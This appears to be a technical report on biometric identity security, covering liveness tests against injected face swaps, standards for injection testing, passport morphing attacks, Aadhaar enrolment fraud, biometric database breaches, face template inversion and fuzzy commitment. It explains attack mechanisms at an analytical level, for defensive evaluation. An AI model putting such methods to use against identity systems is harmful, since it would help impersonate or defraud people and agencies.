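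A real-time face swap can reproduce the gesture requested in a liveness challenge, so completing the gesture no longer proves much. The challenge is still useful if it causes visible errors in the swap, for example when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of the face.

### Random gestures against live face swaps

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested which gestures do this. Six volunteers completed 108 webcam sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 using a face swap injected through a virtual camera. Half of the swaps came from DeepFaceLive and half from FaceFusion. The volunteers impersonated 24 people in total, whom the team matched to them by gender and ethnic group.

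Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five, six or nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering part of the face, or doing two things at once. A publicly available deepfake detector, not trained on either tool, gave each piece of video a suspicion score *q*.

The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session (ties count as half):

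$$\text{AUC} = P(q_{\text{attack}} > q_{\text{genuine}})$$

A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every genuine session has an AUC of 1. The measure needs no threshold, so it doesn't show how many people a service would wrongly turn away.

The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 while they performed the gestures, which means it ranked about 12% of pairs wrongly in the first case and about 1% in the second.

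Much of the gain may have come from the extra footage rather than the gestures themselves. No single category of gesture scored above 0.943 against either tool, while holding still scored 0.847 against DeepFaceLive and 0.910 against FaceFusion. The team reached 0.988 only by averaging the scores of all the gestures in a session. A fairer comparison would also have had the volunteers hold still for as long as the gestures took.

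Covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. This is probably because the team had switched on an option that keeps hands and other objects visible in front of the swapped face, but they did not repeat the test with the option off. This was one of eight comparisons, and they did not correct for the chance that one would stand out by luck.

Responses were also slower in the face-swapped sessions. The median gesture took 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive, partly because the computer needs time to produce the swap. Average response time alone distinguished genuine from swapped sessions with an AUC of 0.732, and the delay was clearest when people covered their faces. A faster computer would shrink the gap, though, and an honest user who is slow to follow instructions could look like an attacker; the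 study included no volunteers older than 51.

The complete system, which also required users to finish every gesture in time, accepted two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Even if the sessions were independent, four rejections out of 36 would be compatible with a true BPCER anywhere from 3% to 26%, and they were not independent, because the same six people took part throughout. All six came from one broad ethnic group and sat in daylight, and the team excluded sessions that timed out. Firc and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. It supports asking for several random gestures, but a government can't use it to predict error rates or to determine which gestures will work against future tools.

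### The movement of a handheld phone

People taking a selfie raise the phone, hold it fairly still and then lower it. The phone's motion sensors record these movements, which are missing when the phone is on a stand and barely moves. For *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 seated people, all using the same phone model. They trained detectors on these recordings and tested them on 35 imitation attacks.

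The detector that missed the fewest attacks also flagged 2.4% of genuine captures. It caught all six attacks in which the phone lay on a table or mount, and nine of the 11 in which someone held the phone up to another screen. It caught only four of 18 recordings of genuine movement that the team had shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds to mimic the delay of a live swap. The samples are so small that catching six out of six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%.

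None of the 35 was a real injection. The method assumes that the attacker isn't holding the phone normally or cannot match the movement to the video. If someone holds a modified phone normally while its software replaces the picture, the motion data is genuine, and Rantahalvari and colleagues accept that motion evidence alone cannot stop this. An advantage of the method is that users don't have to do anything extra.

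### What NIST requires and what it recommends

Section 3.14 of the guideline by Temoshok and colleagues covers injection and forged media in remote identity checks for US federal agencies. It applies to both automated checks and video calls with staff.

| Defence | Automated check | Video call with staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls that look for a virtual camera, an emulator or a modified phone | Required | Required |
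| Authenticated, protected channels | Required | Required |
| Analysis of all media for signs of tampering | Required | Required |
| Device attestation or authentication of the sensor | Recommended | Recommended |
| Search for signatures of known deepfake tools | Recommended | Recommended |
| Human review to catch the software's errors | Recommended | Recommended |
| Random requests to the user | Not specified | Required |
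| Staff training in spotting manipulated video | Not applicable | Required |

The biggest gap is that section 3.14 sets no maximum error rate. A service must keep successful presentation attacks below 7%, but it could meet the injection rules with a detector that misses half of all deepfakes. It must test its image analysis on available forgeries and document the share it misses, and agencies can see those figures on request. Agencies should ask for them, and also for the BPCER, because the rules require several layers and false alarms accumulate across them. If a service combined Verigram's virtual-camera check, at its mildest setting, with Firc and colleagues' system, and their errors were independent, only 0.28% of attacks would pass both checks, but about 24% of genuine users would fail at least one.

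For video calls, Temoshok and colleagues suggest asking the user to move an object between the camera and their face. The ISO/IEC draft includes the same suggestion. Firc and colleagues' result with FaceFusion is a reason to test this check against current tools before relying on it.

Biometric Update reports that services the Kantara Initiative certified under the guideline's previous revision can wait until their next three-yearly assessment. Some may therefore go years before an assessor checks their injection defences. France is stricter about human involvement, as its certification scheme for remote identity checks (PVID) does not allow a fully automated service, according to LSTI's *What is a Remote Identity Verification Provider (PVID)?*.

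### How a laboratory tests for injection

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 fills part of the gap that NIST leaves, because it tells laboratories how to attack a product. It has three levels, and so does the draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which follows the same approach. The 2024 draft sets these minimums:

| Level | Kinds of false content | Injection methods | Effort |
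| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days |

The basic level involves no attacks at all, so a buyer needs to ask which level a product passed.

Under the draft, the laboratory begins with a document that describes the product, the threats to it and its defences. The testers then try to get any image at all into the video stream. If they fail in the time allowed, they don't need to prepare deepfakes. If they succeed, they inject increasingly difficult material. One success identifies a weakness, and repeating it shows that an attacker could exploit that weakness.

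The testers then score each successful attack, giving more points the more time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it required. An attack counts against the product only if its score is low enough for the level of the test. A staff member of the test laboratory iBeta puts the limit at about 39 points for the substantial level and 49 for the high level in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post in Biometric Update. A product can therefore pass even if the laboratory broke into it, provided the attack was hard enough. As tools improve, the same attack will score fewer points, and a product that once passed might fail a repeat of the test.

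This evaluation looks for a way in, whereas liveness tests mostly measure how often fakes succeed. The approach suits injection because an attacker who finds one reliable route can use it thousands of times. But it gives buyers no error rate for comparing products, and a criminal group can spend far more than 30 person-days looking. Laboratories also measure how often the system mistakes genuine users for attackers (BPCER). The draft gives a BPCER above 15% as an example of a failing result, which is a lenient limit for a public service. The draft also does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic hardware, so a certificate does not show that a phone's attestation is sound.

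The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, reported in July 2025 that the European rules for remote identity checks, ETSI TS 119 461, would make tests against CEN/TS 18099 mandatory from the end of 2026. In the same paper, *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, which covers enrolment in the EU's digital identity wallet, they warned that test specifications were neither widely available nor harmonised across Europe. The 2024 proposal for ISO/IEC 25456 set a target publication date of July 2027, and in mid-2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft.

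ANSSI and BSI also point to a gap that neither document covers. Remote checks usually film an identity document as well as a face, and an attacker can inject fake video of either, but no standard existed for testing defences against injected identity documents. They recommend reading the identity document's chip wherever possible, because the issuing state digitally signs the chip's data and an edited video cannot change it. Some countries' laws restrict reading the chip. The signature shows that the state issued the photograph on the chip, but the photograph could still blend the faces of more than one person.

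## False and merged identities at enrolment

An attacker who gets a false record accepted when he registers can use his own live face from then on, whereas one who wears a mask has to fool the system at every visit. The liveness check and the matcher both correctly pass him, because he is alive and in front of the camera and the template is his. The fraud also spreads, because banks and other agencies accept a passport or national identity card as proof when they open their own records.

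An attacker might share an identity with an accomplice, register a second time under another name, or register somebody who doesn't exist.

### One photograph that matches two people

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) opens with a criminal who wants to fly abroad but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he calls a friend. The friend can apply for a passport in his own name with a morph, a photograph that blends both faces. His papers are genuine, and the photograph looks like him to the clerk. Automated border gates compare a live picture of the traveller with the image in the passport's chip (Ferrara and Franco, 2022), so either man can use the passport. *Face Morphing*, a page from the group's laboratory at the University of Bologna, credits the 2014 paper as the first demonstration that face recognition is very sensitive to this attack.

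The geometry of embeddings explains why. Scale the embeddings of the two men's photographs, *a* and *b*, to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Suppose that the morph's embedding *m* lies exactly halfway:

$$m = \frac{a+b}{\lVert a+b \rVert}, \qquad a \cdot m = b \cdot m = \cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

The morph matches both photographs if cos(θ/2) is at least the threshold *t*. Unrelated faces usually have embeddings at roughly a right angle, so each has a similarity of about 0 to the other and about 0.71 to the morph.

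At the gate, the system compares a new photograph with the morph. Suppose that a new photograph of either man scores 0.7 against his own old one, and that the difference between the two is unrelated to the other man's face. The new photograph then scores 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.49 against the morph. With a threshold of 0.4, both men pass. These numbers are illustrative, and a real morph is rarely exactly halfway between the two faces, but morph scores do tend to fall between same-person scores and stranger scores.

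The attack gets easier if the two people look alike. If the angle is 60° instead of 90°, the gate score rises to about 0.61. Adding people makes the attack harder, because three unrelated faces would each score only about 0.40.

In May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan showed that leading developers' algorithms had come to make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs over seven years but had become little or no more resistant to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. The geometry suggests a reason. If better software raises the score for two pictures of the same man from 0.7 to 0.9, his score against the morph also rises, from 0.49 to 0.64. Operators could raise the threshold, but they would then turn away more people with old or poor passport photographs.

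Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, gives an example in which one leading algorithm matched a morph to both people whose faces were blended to make it. Fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high.

### Passports with morphed photographs

Morphs have already reached real passports. In September 2018, Der Spiegel reported that the German activist group Peng Kollektiv had got a photomontage into a passport. A speaker at a 2022 face recognition conference presented morphing cases from Slovenia. NIST's operational guidance, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), cites both and adds that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work. Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation, because an office without detection software has little chance of noticing a good one.

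### Detection with one photograph or two

A passport office that has only the submitted photograph can use single-image detection. The software checks for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris and nostrils or skin whose texture changes across the face. An attacker can retouch these traces. Printing and scanning the picture hides more of them, and many passport offices accept printed photographs by post and scan them.

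Two-image detection, also called differential detection, compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live picture from a border gate. It usually uses face recognition to measure how much the two faces differ, so it depends less on which program made the morph.

The 2020 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique.

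That weakness remains, although the best results have improved a lot. The table combines figures that NIST published with its guidance in August 2025, a result from Grother's May 2025 talk, a result Ngan gave in 2026, and the German vendor secunet's account of its own NIST test.

| Detector and test | Genuine photographs flagged | Morphs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One image, familiar morphing software (NIST, best case) | 1% | Up to 100% |
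| One image, unfamiliar morphing software (NIST) | 1% | Can fall well below 40% |
| Two images (Grother) | 0.5% | About 80% |
| Two images, handmade morphs (secunet) | About 1% | 82% |
| Two images, handmade morphs (secunet) | About 4% | 94% |
| Two images, a leading detector (Ngan, 2026) | 1% | About 72% |

The 2026 figure is lower than some from 2025, but this doesn't mean that detectors got worse, because the tests used different morphs. NIST keeps adding new kinds of morph, including two recent ones made with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. *FATE MORPH*, the evaluation's results page, now compares detectors at a stricter setting, where they are allowed to flag no more than 0.3% of genuine photographs.

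The geometry also implies that two-image detection is weaker against morphs of people who look alike. In the example above, a genuine traveller scores 0.70 against his passport and a morph of two unrelated people scores 0.49, but a morph of two lookalikes scores 0.61. An attacker with many possible accomplices can therefore pick a lookalike and improve his chances both at the gate and against the detector. Ageing lowers genuine scores into the same range, so someone with a nine-year-old passport is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

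Suppose an agency checks a million passport renewals against earlier photographs, and 100 of the renewals contain morphs. At Ngan's 2026 rates, the detector would catch 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, or about 140 false alarms for every morph caught. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases later. This would delay nobody and give agencies their first real estimate of how common morphs are.

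Ngan and Grother advise taking a fresh, high-quality photograph of a flagged traveller and comparing it with both the passport photograph and the picture from the gate. The fresh photograph should match the passport better than the gate picture did. If it still scores far below the normal range for two photographs of the same person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, the passport photograph may well be a morph. Officers can also check whether moles, scars and ear shapes differ. If the chip holds fingerprints, comparing those is more reliable, because passport offices usually collect them in person.

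An agency with a central photograph database can also search it for the submitted picture. In an honest renewal, the search returns the applicant's earlier photographs with very high scores. If the picture is a morph, the search returns weaker matches, perhaps to two different people. In a first application, where there should be no match, a morph may return the accomplice.

### Taking the photograph at the office

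The most effective defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. If a trained official takes the picture and sends it straight to the issuing agency, the applicant cannot blend it with anyone else's. This also stops wholly artificial faces. Grother points out that an attacker can generate these almost for free, and that a search for existing enrolments won't catch them because the person doesn't exist.

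Live capture requires applicants to travel, which can mean a long journey in rural areas. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising vetted photographers at town halls and post offices. Another option is a photo booth that transmits directly to the agency, but it needs its own liveness check because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph. A secure phone app also needs defences against injection. Ngan and Grother rate all unattended methods as less trustworthy than an official with a camera.

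Even with attended capture, a corrupt official can enrol the wrong person, and photographs accepted under the old rules stay in use until the documents expire. A country that issues ten-year passports would therefore need morph detection at its borders for up to ten years after the change. It would need detection for longer for foreign passports, although Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip the check for passports from countries known to use live enrolment.

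### Searching for someone who is already enrolled

Live capture shows that the applicant is a real person but not that he is new to the register. Only deduplication can find out whether he is already there under another name. It normally works in this order:

1. The software compares the newcomer's fingerprints, irises or face with every template in the register.
2. It produces a candidate list of the records that score above the threshold, with the closest first.
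3. A trained examiner compares the newcomer with each candidate, looking at the images and the personal details.
4. The examiner clears the newcomer, confirms a duplicate, or asks for a new capture if the images are too poor to decide.

*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), describes how Aadhaar checks enrolments for duplicates. Aadhaar searches first by personal details, then by fingerprints and irises. The authority, UIDAI, uses matching systems from three vendors. If one system finds a duplicate, another checks it, and staff review the case before any rejection.

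By March 2019 UIDAI had issued about 1.11 billion numbers after an automated search and 8.9 million after manual deduplication. The 8.9 million were presumably people whom the software had flagged and staff had cleared. If staff were right about them, the software had wrongly flagged about eight in every 1,000 successful applicants, and automatically refusing everyone it flagged would have shut out nearly nine million people.

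That rate is about eight times the maximum false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 1,000 that Temoshok and colleagues set for US federal identity services. They also require a privacy risk assessment for such searches. Staff who review matches must be trained to compare faces and pass a new assessment every year. The training should include relatives and twins.

### False duplicates and hidden ones

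False matches between twins alone could push a face-only register over the limit. Grother shows algorithms from Idemia and Paravision falsely matching twins, and also two sisters, at thresholds where fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would produce a match. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3% of US births in 2022. If a whole population with that share of multiple births enrolled, about 1.5% of people would have a twin already in the register when they enrolled. If the software confused one in ten of these pairs, the FPIR would be 1.5 in 1,000 before counting any false matches between unrelated people. Fingerprints and irises help because they differ even between identical twins.

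Ngan hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also resist morphs. This makes sense, since both problems come from faces that are close to a person's template but are not that person's.

A worn fingerprint or poor image leaves the matcher few details to compare, so the print may resemble a stranger's by chance or fail to match an earlier print of the same finger. The people affected are often poor or old. An answer to the Parliament of India names senior citizens and manual labourers as groups that often have trouble with fingerprint checks, and recommends face or iris checks for people with worn prints.

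Someone who wants a second identity can give a deliberately bad sample so that the search for duplicates finds no match, and a bribed operator can accept it. The new record then looks like any other. Collecting ten fingerprints and two irises makes this harder, because the applicant has to spoil nearly all of them. Software can also require another attempt when quality is low, but a strict minimum excludes people whose fingers really are worn. A better safeguard is to let them enrol with another trait and to audit operators who record unusually many poor samples or exemptions.

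Biometrics can't be used to deduplicate some people. By March 2019, UIDAI had given numbers to 569,196 residents with no usable biometrics and to nearly 115 million children under five, together about 9% of all numbers issued. The auditor objected that issuing numbers to young children based on their parents' biometrics did not establish that each child was unique.

India's national auditor, CAG, found that UIDAI, the agency that issues Aadhaar numbers, had cancelled more than 475,000 of them as duplicates by November 2019. It also found that different residents had received numbers with the same biometric data. According to The Wire, UIDAI replied that its deduplication was 99.9% accurate, with a caveat about residents with poor biometrics. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it means the share of duplicates caught or the share of genuine new applicants correctly accepted.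 Fewer than one in 2,000 numbers were cancelled, but this counts only the duplicates that somebody noticed after enrolment.

### The tampering with Aadhaar's enrolment software

To register the population quickly, UIDAI let private agencies enrol people from 2010. Their laptops ran an official program, the Enrolment Client Multi-Platform (ECMP), which had to work offline because many villages had poor internet connections. It stored each enrolment as an encrypted packet and uploaded it later. To control thousands of distant operators, UIDAI used checks that ran on the laptops in the operators' possession. The program required operators to sign in with a fingerprint or iris scan, and it used GPS to check that the laptop was at an authorised centre.

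In September 2017, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested ten members of an alleged gang that had cloned operators' fingerprints, according to The Hans India's *Fresh concerns after Aadhaar racket busted* (2017). NDTV reported that the police also found tampered copies of the enrolment program.

A year later, HuffPost India's *UIDAI's Aadhaar Software Hacked, ID Database Compromised, Experts Confirm* (2018) described a modified version that sellers on WhatsApp offered for as little as 2,500 rupees, about $35. Several security experts who examined it for the outlet found that it removed the operator's biometric sign-in, disabled the GPS check and made the iris check less strict, so that a photograph of an operator might pass. HuffPost India's *UIDAI Aadhaar Hack* (2018), published three days later, reported that another analyst had counted 26 changes, including bypassing the supervisor's sign-off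 and removing both the count of failed fingerprint matches and the test for altered program files.

Many users of the modified program probably wanted to save labour rather than create false identities. A former operator told the outlet that the official payment was only 30 rupees per enrolment, and the modified program let one operator run several machines at once.

UIDAI (2018) dismissed similar reports in May, and in September it called the new one "completely incorrect and irresponsible". It said its central servers would reject any false packet because they check the operator, machine and agency behind every packet and compare the applicant's ten fingerprints and both irises with those of every Aadhaar holder. It also said it had blacklisted more than 50,000 operators.

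The central question in the dispute is whether UIDAI's servers could recognise a packet from the modified program. HuffPost India argued that they might not be able to, because public documents suggested that the laptop itself checked the operator's fingerprint and sent only a record of the result. The publication couldn't test this because uploading false data is a crime, and UIDAI published no technical evidence. The experts' findings are good evidence that the program disabled the local checks, but they don't show that any false record entered the database.

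UIDAI's defence also didn't fully support its claim that ghost entries were impossible. A central search can stop a person from enrolling twice if the samples are good, but it can't detect someone enrolling for the first time under a false name, because there is no earlier record to find. Preventing that depends on honest operators and genuine documents, and the modified program removed the controls on operators.

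UIDAI began to tighten enrolment before the HuffPost reports. In February 2018 it ended its contracts with village service centres and left the work to banks and government institutions. UIDAI's *Manual for Aadhaar Seva Kendra using Online ECMP Version 5.5.5.9* (2019) shows that it had an online version of the enrolment software by January 2019. Online software can move checks from the operator's computer to a server the operator doesn't control. UIDAI's *Strengthening of Aadhaar Enrolment Ecosystem* (2022) restricted new adult enrolments to designated centres but left those of children under five unrestricted. The government also added faces to the deduplication search, according to Moneylife's *Nearly 6 Lakh 'Duplicate' Aadhaar Cancelled*.

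Operators' accounts are still a target. In July 2026, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested the alleged leader of a group accused of using forged birth and school certificates to obtain Aadhaar numbers for foreign nationals. ThePrint reported that the group had allegedly used authorised operators' logins remotely. If the allegations are true, moving the program online and restricting the centres did not stop someone elsewhere from using a genuine operator's account.

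### When a central search is worth its cost

A central search can detect that two offices have enrolled the same person, which local checks can't do when each office keeps a separate register. This matters most where each extra record takes something from somebody else. An economist told HuffPost India that because food rations have fixed quotas, a person who draws several shares leaves genuine claimants without any. In a voter register, a duplicate could let someone vote twice.

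An honest applicant who is wrongly flagged as a duplicate, such as a labourer with worn fingers or a twin, can go without food while the case waits for review. A register that serves basic needs should therefore give flagged applicants provisional access and set a deadline for the review. This would let some fraudsters collect benefits for a few weeks, which seems a smaller harm than leaving thousands of honest people without food.

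The other drawback of searching everyone is that the operator has to hold everyone's biometric data in one searchable database, which can also be used to identify a protester from a photograph or fingerprint. A government service that only needs to check whether an applicant owns the passport he presents can compare him with the biometric data on the passport's chip, without a central database.

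## Stolen biometric databases and the protection of templates

If an agency keeps everyone's biometric data in one searchable database, an intruder can copy it all from one place. Copying leaves the records intact and usable, so the agency may not notice the theft for months. The harm depends on whether the database held images or templates, which traits they came from, and what other personal details the agency kept with them.

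### Images and templates

A stolen image can be used against any system. A thief can show a picture of a face to a camera, animate it for an injection attack or blend it into a morph. A thief can also copy a fingerprint from a picture of it, as the thieves in Karnataka did with thumbprints from property records.

A stolen face template is a list of numbers that is of little use without the network that produced it. Different face recognition networks, such as ArcFace and FaceNet, turn the same photograph into unrelated lists. Many networks are free to download or sold as software kits. A thief who has the right one can identify a stranger by comparing a photograph with the stolen templates. The thief can also find people who appear in two stolen databases, if both used the same network, and can try to reconstruct faces from the templates.

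Some laws favour storing templates over images. Since June 2025, Chinese rules have forbidden organisations to store raw face images unless the law requires it or the person separately consents (Shen, Gan and Xia, *LBFTI*, 2026). But an operator that keeps only templates can't switch to a better network without photographing everyone again, and its examiners have no images to check when the software reports a possible duplicate.

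### Fingerprints stolen from governments and companies

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation files, including the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. That September, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed, OPM (2015) raised its count of people whose fingerprints had been stolen to about 5.6 million. It told the victims that federal experts considered the ability to misuse fingerprint data limited "as of now", and that a working group would study how adversaries might use it in future. OPM also announced a contract for services to protect the victims from identity theft.

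In August 2019, researchers working with vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, found much of the database behind BioStar 2 open to anyone on the internet. BioStar 2 is a door-access system made by the South Korean company Suprema. The researchers reported that they could see more than a million people's fingerprints, as well as face data and unencrypted passwords. They could also change records, which is a separate danger from theft. Suprema closed the gap about a week after the discovery.

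More recently, intruders had access to the network of New York's public hospitals from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026, nine days after staff first noticed suspicious activity. They copied fingerprints and palm prints as well as medical and financial files, and probably got in through a supplier, according to NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). Biometric Update's *Data breach exposes medical, financial, biometric data of 1.8 million* puts the number of people affected at 1.8 million or more, but not all of them had their prints copied.

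The hospitals offered two years of credit monitoring to everyone who had been a patient or employee since 2020, and advised people to change any exposed passwords. Credit monitoring may catch a loan taken out in a victim's name, but it won't detect someone using a copy of the victim's palm. Because the palm won't change, the copy could still be used after the two years end. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to NYC Health + Hospitals on data breach* (2026), a senator asked for more information by 18 June.

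Private identity services also hold large collections of images. In August 2026, a researcher found more than nine million images in an exposed database belonging to ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*. A few weeks later, IDScan confirmed a breach after 170 million identity documents went on sale, McConvey (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*.

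A supplier may be able to obtain identity data without breaking in. According to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026), the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that a supplier of airport checkpoint equipment could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the responsible agency knowing. This isn't evidence that the supplier took any images.

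### Rebuilding a face from its template

Many operators have treated templates as anonymous. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reversing templates, calls this a mistake and adds that many commercial services return embeddings or similarity scores through their APIs.

The usual method of reversing a template, called template inversion, requires the stolen template and the ability to run the recognition network, but no knowledge of its internals. The attacker runs public photographs through the network to get a template for each, then trains a second network to turn templates back into pictures. The second network learns, without using any photographs of the victims, to produce pictures that resemble the original photographs and yield nearly the same templates.

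In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure how well faces can be rebuilt from the templates of deep networks. They compared each rebuilt face with the photograph behind the stolen template, which shows whether it would open the account at the breached service. They also compared it with a different photograph of the same person, which is closer to an attack on another service where the victim has an account. When they used the rebuilt faces to search a separate collection of photographs, the right person came first in 92.8% of cases, even though the collection held a different photograph from the one behind the template. An attacker can therefore use an inverted template to identify someone as well as to impersonate them.

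Later methods produce better faces. Shen, Gan and Xia train separate networks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to join the parts into a whole face. The table gives acceptance rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000.

| Method and source of the template | Accepted against the same photograph | Accepted against another photograph |
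| --- | --- | --- |
| Mai and colleagues, FaceNet | 95.2% | 58.1% |
| LBFTI, ArcFace | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| GMoE-FTI, ArcFace | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| GMoE-FTI, six networks not used in training | 25–37% | 15–17% |

The first two rows use different recognition networks, so the rise from 58% to 95% isn't due only to better inversion. The LBFTI faces also passed a second recognition network, ElasticFace, which wasn't used in training and accepted 94.1% of them when compared with another photograph of the same person. On AgeDB, where photographs of the same person can be many years apart, ArcFace accepted only about 33% when compared with another photograph.

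*GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who doesn't know which network made the stolen templates. Older inverters trained on ArcFace templates succeeded on about 0.1% of templates from other networks, which is the rate expected by chance at this threshold. The new method sorts recognition networks into five families by how their templates are spread out in space, then trains one inverter for each family and a classifier that decides how much weight each inverter gets. It isn't obvious why this works so well, because two networks trained separately would normally orient their templates differently, and knowing the general shape of the space doesn't reveal the orientation. But if the result holds up, an operator can't rely on keeping the name of its network secret to protect its templates.

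These attacks would succeed less often against a well-run service. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times NIST's limit for federal identity services. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier inversion attacks that succeeded 94% to 98% of the time at 1 in 1,000, and one that succeeded 73% of the time at 1 in 10,000. The testers also fed the rebuilt faces directly to the recognition software, so liveness and injection checks could not stop them.

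### Why a fingerprint can't be hashed like a password

The international standard on protecting biometric data is ISO/IEC 24745. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines three properties that a protected template should have:

- Irreversibility: nobody can use the protected template to learn anything about the biometric data it came from.
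- Unlinkability: nobody can tell that two protected templates belong to the same person, or trace either one to that person.
- Renewability: the operator can make many unlinkable templates from one person's biometric data, each of which still recognises them, so it can replace a stolen template without needing a new finger.

An ordinary embedding has none of these properties, and encrypting it on disk does not add them if the server decrypts it before every comparison. Disk encryption is still worthwhile because it makes a stolen backup useless, but an intruder on the running server may find both the key and the decrypted template.

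Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and checks that the two values are identical. The researchers who found the BioStar 2 database criticised Suprema for not storing fingerprints this way, but two readings of the same finger are almost never identical. Hash functions are designed to turn even a tiny change in the input into a completely different output, so the hash of a user's second reading would be no closer to the first than a stranger's.

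### A lock that tolerates small errors

In 1999, Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg published a way around this called fuzzy commitment. It uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors introduced in transmission. *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 2013, a later copy of the paper) treats the fingerprint reading as a damaged codeword.

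The simplest code repeats each bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote in each group of three. Suppose that the system picks the random key 10, which becomes the codeword *c* = 111000, and that the enrolled reading is *x* = 101101. The system compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ (the operation ⊕):

$$\delta = x \oplus c = 101101 \oplus 111000 = 010101$$

It stores this difference *δ* and a hash of the codeword, and deletes the key, the codeword and the reading. When the person returns, the sensor gives *x′* = 101001, in which the fourth bit has changed. The system applies the stored difference to the new reading:

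$$x' \oplus \delta = 101001 \oplus 010101 = 111100$$

The majority vote turns 111 into 1 and 100 into 0, which recovers the key 10. The system rebuilds the codeword 111000, hashes it, and accepts the person because the result matches the stored hash. The code can repair one wrong bit in each group. Two wrong bits in the same group would give the wrong key, and the system would reject an honest user.

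The stored difference reveals part of the reading. Without it, the six bits could be any of 64 combinations. A thief who has it knows that the reading is the difference combined with one of the four codewords, so only 010101, 010010, 101101 and 101010 remain. He can then hash each codeword and see which hash matches the stored one. A real system needs far more possible keys, and Juels and Wattenberg recommend about 80 bits. Their example is a code with 511-bit codewords and 76-bit keys that can repair up to 85 wrong bits, almost 17% of the reading. A code that tolerates more errors generally has to use shorter keys, which are easier to guess.

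Their security proof assumes that every possible reading is equally likely, but some fingerprint and face readings are more common than others. In the small example, if nearly everyone's reading began with 10, the thief could discard two of the four candidates without checking them against the hash. Other researchers have built attacks that exploit such patterns, including the one in *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme*.

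The difference can also link two records. Suppose that two agencies enrol the same finger, with readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ and separate random codewords. Combining the two stored differences gives

$$\delta_1 \oplus \delta_2 = (c_1 \oplus c_2) \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$$

In the codes engineers normally use, combining two codewords gives another codeword. Two readings from the same finger differ in only a few places, so combining their stored records gives a string very close to a codeword. With the 511-bit code, a random string would fall within 85 bits of a codeword less than once in 10³⁰ tries, so a thief holding both databases could link people with near certainty. The basic scheme therefore lacks unlinkability unless the designer adds a protection such as a secret reshuffling of the bits at each agency.

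A thief can still guess fingers instead of keys, by trying a collection of other people's readings on his stolen copy, where no limit on attempts applies. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, he can expect to succeed after about 10,000 strangers, which amounts to about 13 bits of protection, however long the key is. Success gives him the codeword, which he can combine with *δ* to recover the victim's exact enrolled reading. Some version of this attack works against every scheme in which the stolen data is enough to run a comparison. To prevent it, the operator has to keep part of the secret somewhere else, such as in a password, a card or a tamper-resistant chip.

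### Changing the template, encrypting it, or putting it on a card

A cancellable template is one that the operator has altered with a secret transformation and can replace by choosing a new one. Rotation is a simple example. If *R* rotates every embedding in the same way, the angles between them stay the same:

$$(Ru) \cdot (Rv) = u \cdot v$$

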